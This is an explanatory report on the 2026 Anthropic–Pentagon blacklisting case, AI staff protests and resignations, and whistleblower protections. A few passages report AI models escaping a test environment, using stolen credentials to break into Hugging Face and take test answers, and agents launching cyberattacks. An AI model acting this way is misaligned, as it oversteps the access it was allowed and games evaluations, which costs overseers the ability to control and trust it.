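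The appeals court's majority accepted the worry about later versions. Courthouse News reported that at the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar suggested the Pentagon could deal with the risk by choosing which new models to use, without blacklisting the company. The judges answered in their ruling that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also quotes their fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

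Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, also warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling means a safeguard against foreign spying could be used to coerce suppliers.

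The disagreement about motive affects what other companies risk by refusing the clause. If Lin is right, a supplier that refuses quietly may lose only its contract, but on the majority's view the refusal itself can justify a ban, however politely expressed.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The label under the 2018 law remains in force unless a court rules otherwise.

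Staff at rival companies supported Anthropic in both courts. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) counts nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees behind a brief filed in California, though Lin's order gives the number as 38. The employees wrote that the best current systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". They also argued that the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract and found another supplier.

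Lin cited their brief as evidence that the punishment would discourage experts from speaking openly. Outsiders can rarely see where staff pressure entered an official decision, as they can here. But the government hadn't disputed that the punishment would have this effect, so Lin would probably have ruled the same way without the brief. In Washington, the government won even though the judges received many briefs for Anthropic and only one for the government.

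### What rivals accepted

Musk's company xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard before Anthropic refused, apparently without public protest from xAI's staff. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's ban. It said it had the same red lines as Anthropic on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software and involve employees with security clearances.

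The wording it published was weaker than this suggests. The Pentagon could use the models for all lawful purposes, but could not let them direct autonomous weapons where law or its own policy required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, so it can remove this limit when it wants to. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater".

Many people at OpenAI were unhappy too. Altman admitted within days that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the deal. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to keep to the same limits as Anthropic. Meanwhile, Claude became the most downloaded free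 app in Apple's American store.

OpenAI's contract changed quickly, which suggests that criticism from staff and customers caused the change. Anthropic's refusal probably helped, because it gave critics stricter terms to compare with OpenAI's. Lima-Strong and Hendrix report that Microsoft, in its own brief supporting Anthropic, cited the OpenAI deal as a sign that Anthropic and the Pentagon could still settle.

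Google and other companies had also accepted lawful-use terms by May. The Pentagon now has several possible suppliers if it wants to use AI for either purpose Anthropic barred.

According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic prohibits. If this is true and remains so, Anthropic's limits would have changed nothing in practice, and the dispute was about who has the right to set them. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's refusal prevented or delayed either use. Its clearest effect so far is on the wording of other companies' contracts.

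### How a supplier can limit use

An AI company has three main ways to limit what a government does with its model. The dispute exposed weaknesses in all of them.

| Instrument | What the supplier can do | How the supplier can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Object to a breach, sue or end the agreement | The customer breaks the terms unseen or finds a more willing supplier |
| Control of access | Monitor use and cut the customer off | The customer runs the model on isolated servers, or the state takes control of access |
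| Trained behaviour | Teach the model to refuse certain requests | The supplier trains a more permissive version, or users find a way round the refusals |

Anthropic relied on the contract. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) explains that once the Pentagon runs Claude on a classified system, the company cannot see how people use it and cannot change it or switch it off. This was Anthropic's best defence against the charge of sabotage, but it was also an admission that the Pentagon could break both limits without the company knowing.

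Anthropic could still ask questions, as it apparently did after the raid in Venezuela. But Michael's memo then listed the company's questions about a military operation among the reasons for considering it a risk. It is very hard for a supplier to enforce its terms if it can't see breaches or safely ask about them.

A supplier can control access better when the model runs on its own servers, as it does for most commercial customers. Microsoft did this when it cut off some services to the Israeli defence ministry. But governments can take the decision away from the company. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and ordered it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months after he banned it. On 21 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, the government also used export controls to make the company block access to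 two of its newest models.

A model keeps its trained behaviour when it runs on a classified system, so this safeguard comes closest to the limits that cryptographers build into their products, though it is much less precise. Claude can refuse a request that is openly about spying on a whole population, but it can't easily tell whether a request to summarise one person's records is part of an ordinary investigation or one of ten million similar requests.

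Customers also push suppliers to relax their limits on use. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked to fix this. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) quotes the company's statement that Claude Gov is less likely to refuse military tasks. Suppliers can also lose customers over refusals. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's observation that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A limit that works in practice is therefore more likely to anger a customer than one that is written down but has no effect.

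### Claude and the war in Iran

On 27 February, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, though the Pentagon had six months to replace it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The Maven system, which Palantir now runs, reportedly still used Claude at the time. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

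Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many officers would have been working at the same time, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

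Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. This matches what Anthropic told the courts, that it cannot see how the military uses its models. It also means the company can neither confirm nor rule out that Claude contributed to the deaths. To find out, investigators would need Maven's records of what Claude produced, who read it and what else they checked, which probably only the Pentagon and its contractors have.

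Even if Claude helped choose the school, this may not have broken Anthropic's terms, which banned weapons that kill without human control but not software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. In a brief supporting neither side, several human rights groups argued that this distinction doesn't hold in practice, because Claude produces targets too quickly for people to judge whether an attack is lawful. They accused the Pentagon and Anthropic of "already jointly committing war crimes". The public evidence doesn't establish that, but the groups are right that human approval is a weak safeguard when the officer has no time to question the target.

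Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep two limits, but neither clearly applied to the most controversial known use of its technology. Its executives may have accepted targeting with human approval as a legitimate part of war. If so, this use was consistent with the company's intentions, which were narrower than many of its admirers assumed.

### Who should decide

The government's main objection to Anthropic's limits was that elected leaders, not Amodei, should decide how the armed forces use AI. Nadella had made the same democratic argument to Microsoft's staff in 2019. The appeals court's majority agreed with the government that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks of military AI.

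Michael gave a practical example of this objection. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing a swarm of incoming drones can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Anthropic denies that it ever wanted to approve operations, and Lin found no evidence that it demanded anything beyond the usage limits. But if Michael's account is accurate, the Pentagon had reason to worry about emergencies.

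Anthropic replies that it never claimed a right to the contract. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose its suppliers, and he offered to help it switch to another. On this view, a company that declines to sell a product for a certain use leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere. Hegseth's remark that he has many other vendors supports this, since a supplier the Pentagon can easily replace has no veto.

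The Pentagon can answer that replacing Claude takes time because contractors had built it into their own products, so Anthropic's terms could interfere with their work for months. The democratic objection would also be much stronger if only one company could supply a vital technology. People who admire Anthropic's limits might feel differently about an executive who refused to let the army defend an ally. But in 2026 several rivals were ready to replace Anthropic, and the Pentagon could have ended the contract without declaring the company a threat.

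The "any lawful use" clause leaves the decision to the law, which has not kept up with AI, as Google's employees also objected. For example, Congress has passed no general law on fully autonomous weapons. In secret programmes, the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful. An elected president has a better claim than a company's chief executive to make these choices on voters' behalf, but Congress has a better claim than either. If Congress banned both uses, the Pentagon couldn't get round the limits by changing suppliers.

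## Resignations and open letters over AI risk

Many AI researchers worry more that models could escape human control than about military customers. Since 2023, some have resigned, signed letters and appealed to governments over this danger. None had as much power over their employer as the OpenAI employees who wanted their chief executive reinstated in November 2023.

### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November, and told staff little about why. Investors and executives pressed for his return over the weekend, but the talks failed. On Sunday night the board chose Emmett Shear, an outsider, as interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, then offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest.

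In a letter published on Monday, employees demanded that the board bring the two men back and then resign, and threatened to follow the men if it did not. Nearly all of the staff soon signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

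The threat worked partly because of its size. OpenAI could not have replaced nine-tenths of its staff before its customers went elsewhere. The directors also had only days to respond, too little time to recruit anyone or win staff over. And the signers said Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, so they could leave without fear of unemployment.

The employees also had money at stake. Many hoped to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed. Once most people had signed, anyone who held out risked owning shares in a company with few employees left. In the Bonn experiments, people behaved more selfishly when they doubted that others would make a sacrifice. At OpenAI, expectations about colleagues helped the protest, because signing became safer as more people signed.

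Nobody knows how many employees would have moved to Microsoft, but the directors could hardly risk losing them. Investors also wanted Altman back, so the staff weren't solely responsible for his return. Still, investor pressure had failed by Sunday night, and the board gave way only after the letter, so the letter was probably decisive.

The employees had overruled the board that was meant to put OpenAI's mission first, but this did not necessarily make AI more dangerous. Shear said the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the non-profit would have lost control of their work altogether. Still, staff use their leverage for whatever most of them want, which in 2023 was Altman's return, so giving them more power may not make AI companies more careful.

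### The pause letter and the departures of 2024

Eight months before the revolt, a much larger group asked for caution and got very little. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories refused, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,000 experts signed, including Yoshua Bengio, and the total later passed 30,000.

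No leading company announced a pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched a competitor, xAI, in July. The signers had made a precise demand, but few of them worked at the companies they wanted to stop, so most could not put pressure on those companies by refusing to work. They may have had more influence on politicians. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November, although ChatGPT's success had already given governments a reason to pay attention.

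The people who left OpenAI in 2024 had worked on the technology themselves. In July 2023, the company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "superalignment" team, which would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Other safety researchers left that year, and some campaigned for a right to warn the public.

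OpenAI created a safety committee of directors and executives, including Altman, less than two weeks after Leike resigned. In September, Altman left the committee, and it gained the power to delay releases. The departures probably contributed to these changes. But Leike had wanted more resources for research on controlling advanced AI, and OpenAI no longer had a team devoted to it. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival, and continued similar work there.

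### Two resignations and a petition in 2026

In February 2026, two more researchers resigned within days of each other. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* quotes a letter in which Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril". Sharma suggested that Anthropic found it hard to let its values guide its actions, but made no specific demand. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its conditional promise to pause training.

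Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, made a narrower complaint in a *New York Times* essay. Hitzig argued that selling advertising would tempt OpenAI to use what people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and careers to influence them, but OpenAI did not give up advertising.

Concern spread much further in July, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment. The models had used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, and taken the answers to the test. Within days, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems help design their successors.

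Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains why the workers turned to the government. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, so each one wants proof that the others are slowing down too. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, points out a possible legal obstacle, since companies that agreed to hold back together could currently face antitrust claims.

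The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, and a policy expert who had talked to many of the signers told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Since executives had signed too, the staff were not really protesting against management, and the statement contained no threat to leave.

By September, more than 1,300 people had signed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, partly because staff were increasingly concerned. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, an Associated Press report, mentions only a pause in some evaluations, which would be a smaller concession. Any pause in training was brief or partial,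 because OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August, a month after the petition.

### Jacob Coxon and David Robinson

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

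Coxon did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. In Stanciuc's summary (*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026), he argued that researchers can see the danger but carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. Coxon thought private companies should not make such a decision alone. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners.

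Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any shares. Giving them up made his warning harder to dismiss as promotion for Anthropic, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, wrote that Coxon was right about what staff believed, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said the most senior employees were the most worried. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, but published a plan to keep building.

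By 13 September, Coxon's post had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had received in 2024. Nolan thinks support from current staff set Coxon's resignation apart. Rank doesn't explain the difference, because Leike had been far more senior. Leaving Anthropic doesn't explain it either, because Joe Benton had left its safety team about two weeks before Coxon and drawn far less attention. Hubinger and Marks could confirm what people inside Anthropic believed because they still worked there, which suggests that resigning is more effective when some colleagues stay and speak up.

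The timing also helped Coxon's post spread. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face and AI's mathematical breakthroughs made outsiders more willing to believe that the technology was dangerous. Lambert thinks Coxon had no idea how far the post would spread. Another researcher who wrote a similar post could not count on the same reaction.

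In October, David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and criticised its methods in *The Atlantic*. Robinson had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson objected that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Robinson wanted AI companies to work as carefully as nuclear power plants do.

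This criticism was more specific than Coxon's and came from someone who knew OpenAI's safety process well. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safeguards. It was pausing training at about the same time, but no public evidence connects the pause to Robinson's departure. OpenAI already had a reason to pause because its agents had taken unauthorised actions.

### Whether to leave or stay

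Coxon said that many colleagues stayed because they thought the race would happen anyway, so the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. In an open letter on 8 October, Bengio (2026) urged those who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He admitted that his love of the research had once led him to tell himself the risks were remote, and he thought staff might be making the same mistake.

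Bengio argued that companies' safety work does not slow the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of getting the next model ready to sell. He rejected the argument that America must build such systems before China, or one company before another, saying that none of them is prepared to do so safely. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time. Instead, he wanted researchers to join organisations such as LawZero, a non-profit he had founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

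Bengio was therefore recruiting for his own organisation, though he acknowledged good reasons to stay, particularly that company staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. A safety researcher at Anthropic can examine a model months before the public sees it, while an outside researcher may need the company's permission to examine it at all.

Others had already argued for working inside AI companies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left a large charitable funder in November 2025 to help Anthropic decide what character and values Claude should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he argued, with some uncertainty, that this might be the most useful thing he could do for AI safety. He still thought AI might destroy humanity and supported holding back its capabilities.

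Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, rejects the idea that every company secretly wants to slow down. He thinks too many competitors don't believe in the risks and would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, because they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to work on the most advanced models. He also thinks a leading company can develop cheap safety measures that others will copy.

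A safety researcher could accept Karnofsky's argument that Anthropic should stay in the race and still do more good elsewhere. Benton moved to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. He hopes to show that outside checks are possible, and he thinks politicians are unlikely to restrain AI while only the companies can see how fast it is improving.

The effect of a resignation also depends on the person's job. Coxon worked on making Anthropic's models more capable, so his departure slowed that work slightly until the company could replace him, which it could probably do. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may build at the same speed with less protection. Bengio's appeal could therefore do harm if many safety researchers left but few of the people who make models more powerful did. Benton's former colleagues feared this because they expected less conscientious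 people to take their places.

People who stay for influence should be able to point to something they have changed. At Google, Alex Turner stayed for months to fight the Pentagon agreement and got no binding limit. Hubinger's support for Coxon visibly affected public debate, but Anthropic kept building AI. Safety staff may achieve much that outsiders can't see, such as a test that stops a dangerous release, so public evidence probably understates their influence. But they earn high salaries and shares by staying, which gives them a reason to overestimate it.

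There has been no public sign of a mass departure since Bengio's letter. Large departures might change a company in ways that outsiders notice only later. Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger and raced anyway. Several of OpenAI's most worried researchers had already moved to Anthropic, which may explain some of the difference.

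### What companies and governments did next

Public attention to AI risk rose sharply after Coxon's resignation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, credit both the post and the calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies in the following days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, describes a fortnight in which the resignation drew reactions from Congress and Parliament, and politicians on three continents proposed "kill-switch" laws for AI.

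Kahn (2026) reported in mid-September, in *Push for AI regulation mounts*, that President Trump at first resisted calls for a slowdown and attacked Anthropic. But on 29 September, the president and six companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that America would still let the companies regulate themselves.

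The White House published the accord's first deadlines in December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor its models' safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and it should aim to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

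The accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, but the post may not have caused it. The government had already been restricting powerful models that summer. Before the July petition, it had made Anthropic suspend two models and OpenAI delay the full release of another. AI agents had also been breaking into real computer systems. Ruwitch and Martínez (2026) link the companies' new caution to both the security incidents and the resignation in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*. When the UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September, Bengio began his speech with agents that had escaped their test environments and launched cyberattacks, which would have been alarming even if nobody had resigned.

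The accord's content also fits the incidents better. A company whose model has escaped from a test clearly needs monitoring and better controls. Coxon mainly objected to private companies deciding alone whether to build superintelligence, and the accord leaves that decision with them. None of the December deadlines requires a company to slow down.

The commitments come closer to what Benton asked for on 11 September. He wanted independent assessments and minimum standards for safety plans, and the companies have promised weaker versions of both, in which they hire the auditors and set the standards themselves. He also wanted them to report more incidents and near misses and to disclose how fast their models were improving, but the December deadlines include neither. There is no evidence that officials took these ideas from Benton, and many other people had been proposing audits for years.

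Coxon's post would probably have received far less attention, like Leike's, if the incidents hadn't happened. The incidents would probably still have led to some promises without Coxon, though perhaps later or with less publicity. The resignation seems to have made the danger harder for politicians to ignore, but it can't explain much of what the companies promised.

Public alarm did not stop investors either. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, the day after the Center for AI Safety published a statement criticising the risks the company was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people have now signed the statement, including Nobel laureates.

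### Which protests got results

The table compares the main protests over the leadership and safety of AI companies.

| Protest | Numbers | Specific demand | Leverage from leaving | Evidence offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | Over 90% of staff | Bring back Altman and replace the board | Very strong, with jobs waiting | Little | Altman's return and a mostly new board |
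| Pause letter, 2023 | Over 30,000, mostly outsiders | Six-month pause | Almost none | Arguments about future risk | No pause |
| OpenAI safety departures, 2024 | Several people over months | More priority for safety | Weak once they had left | Leike's account of scarce resources | Team disbanded, new safety committee |
| Sharma and Hitzig, 2026 | Two | None from Sharma; Hitzig opposed OpenAI's advertising plans | Weak | Personal accounts | No visible change |
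| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Over 1,300 | Government help with tools to control the pace | None threatened | Recent break-in by AI models | Limited pauses, probably due mainly to the break-in |
| Coxon, 2026 | One, backed by two colleagues | Nothing precise | Weak | Insiders' beliefs, confirmed by colleagues | Enormous attention and more political pressure |
| Robinson, 2026 | One | Much more careful working methods | Weak | Experience of 12 launches | A defence from OpenAI |

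The OpenAI staff got most of what they asked for, and they were the only group in the table with a believable threat to leave. The Maven protest at Google partly fits this pattern, because some employees had resigned and Google feared further damage. Once people resign, they can no longer threaten to leave, and they can influence the company only through colleagues, customers or the public.

Gathering many signatures achieved little when the signers had no leverage, as with the pause letter. A precise demand helped when the target could meet it without giving up much. KAIST's president could promise not to build autonomous weapons and still keep the university's new research centre open, but an AI company that stops training for six months may lose its lead. Evidence helped most when it showed that someone had broken an existing rule. Microsoft cut off services to an Israeli military unit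 after reporters described a use that the company's terms prohibited. Coxon, by contrast, described a danger that Anthropic's leaders already acknowledged, so Amodei could agree with much of the warning without changing course.

Powerful allies may matter as much as any of these features. The OpenAI staff wanted what Microsoft and other investors wanted. Nobody has made a similar threat to slow AI down, so the seven cases can't show whether it would work. Staff who tried would also need somewhere to go. In 2023, Microsoft offered to hire everyone at OpenAI because it wanted to keep building AI. Most of the employers best able to make such an offer today are competing in the race that the protesters would be trying to slow. LawZero and METR are much too small to hire the staff of a frontier AI company.

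## Legal protection, unions and other formal powers of staff

Employees who resign lose most of their leverage, but those who stay and object can be fired. Whistleblower protections, which are laws or contract terms that shield staff from retaliation for reporting danger or wrongdoing, could make it safer to speak up, and a union could make it safer to bargain.

### Why informal protest is fragile

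Most American employers can dismiss a worker for almost any reason. AI companies pay staff partly in shares that usually vest over several years, so a dismissed engineer may lose any that haven't vested. If she holds an H-1B visa, the main one for skilled foreign workers, she normally has up to 60 days to find another employer, change her immigration status or leave the country.

An employee who says only that her company is reckless sounds vague, but if she gives details she may break her confidentiality agreement.

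Whistleblower laws have traditionally protected people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. In 2024, Jan Leike complained that OpenAI's safety team had struggled to get computing power. California's general whistleblower law would probably not have protected an employee who took that complaint to the authorities, because giving a safety team too little computing power is not illegal.

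### OpenAI's exit agreement

In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose all the equity they had earned, worth millions of dollars for some. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had recently left, refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

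Sam Altman said the next day that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo could discuss the terms openly because he had never agreed to them, and the documents made the terms hard for OpenAI to defend.

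Google DeepMind kept its own lifelong ban on disparagement after the scandal, and the ban drew little public attention until Sofia Liguori resigned in October 2026. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that Google then dropped post-employment restrictions for new staff but left existing contracts unchanged. By December, the company was considering amending those too, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026).

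British law overrides any contract term that stops a worker from making a legally protected report of wrongdoing or danger. The clause therefore mattered most for criticism that the law doesn't protect, such as an objection to a lawful military contract. It could also deter people who didn't know their rights from making protected reports. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, quotes an employee who thought the clause's purpose was "to basically intimidate people", even if Google couldn't enforce it.

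### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and ten other current and former OpenAI employees, along with two people from Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away pay or shares that people have already earned.
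- It will give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It will support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found that the signers' case lacked detail. In the *New York Times* article that accompanied the letter, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signers said their agreements prevented them from saying more. That may well have been true, but outsiders could not judge how serious the hidden problems were.

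### What California's law protects

Laws passed since the letter help people who warn of a catastrophe much more than people who object to a customer. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has protected staff since January 2026. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, any employee may report that her company has broken the law. Violations include making false statements about its models' risks, hiding a serious incident and ignoring its own safety framework. Only "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report dangers that break no law.

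Those dangers are limited to single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, would probably have been a covered employee, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on making Anthropic's models more capable, might not have been.

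SB 53 protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, but not those who go to the press. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company updates the employee every month and gives its directors a summary every quarter. If the report accuses a director, that director doesn't receive it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*.

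An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it, and the company may have to pay her legal fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have treated her the same way without the report. This rule helps her a lot, because a counterfactual is usually hard to prove. The state's own penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

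Contractors, who often test models for dangerous abilities, get no protection under the bill. An amendment removed them, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. LawAI doubts that a report would achieve much when no law has been broken, because the attorney general then has no clear mandate to intervene.

SB 53 gives even less protection to staff who object to military work, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. To be protected, a Google engineer who fears that the Pentagon will use Gemini carelessly to choose targets would need evidence that someone was breaking the law.

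### Other states, Europe and Congress

Staff in New York and Illinois already have some protection under general whistleblower laws, before the two states' AI laws take effect in January 2027. New York's whistleblower law covers contractors and, according to LawAI, applies to a significant danger to even one person. Illinois's whistleblower law also covers substantial dangers to public health or safety.

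The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. Staff can report a breach anonymously to the European Commission's AI Office through an online channel that opened in November 2025, and protection from retaliation for such reports began in August 2026. The directive also covers contractors and job applicants, and it protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. This last protection comes close to the letter's fourth demand. But the report has to concern a breach of the law, and the AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

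US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report violations of law or a company's failure to respond to substantial dangers, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It covers contractors and former employees, who would only have to act in good faith, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. They could complain to the Labor Department and then sue, and could win their job back with double back pay (congress.wiki, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). No contract could waive these rights.

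The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

### Taking complaints to officials

Some OpenAI staff used formal routes before most of these laws existed. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements could discourage staff from talking to authorities. Grassley's office had a copy of their letter, and ten months later he introduced the federal bill.

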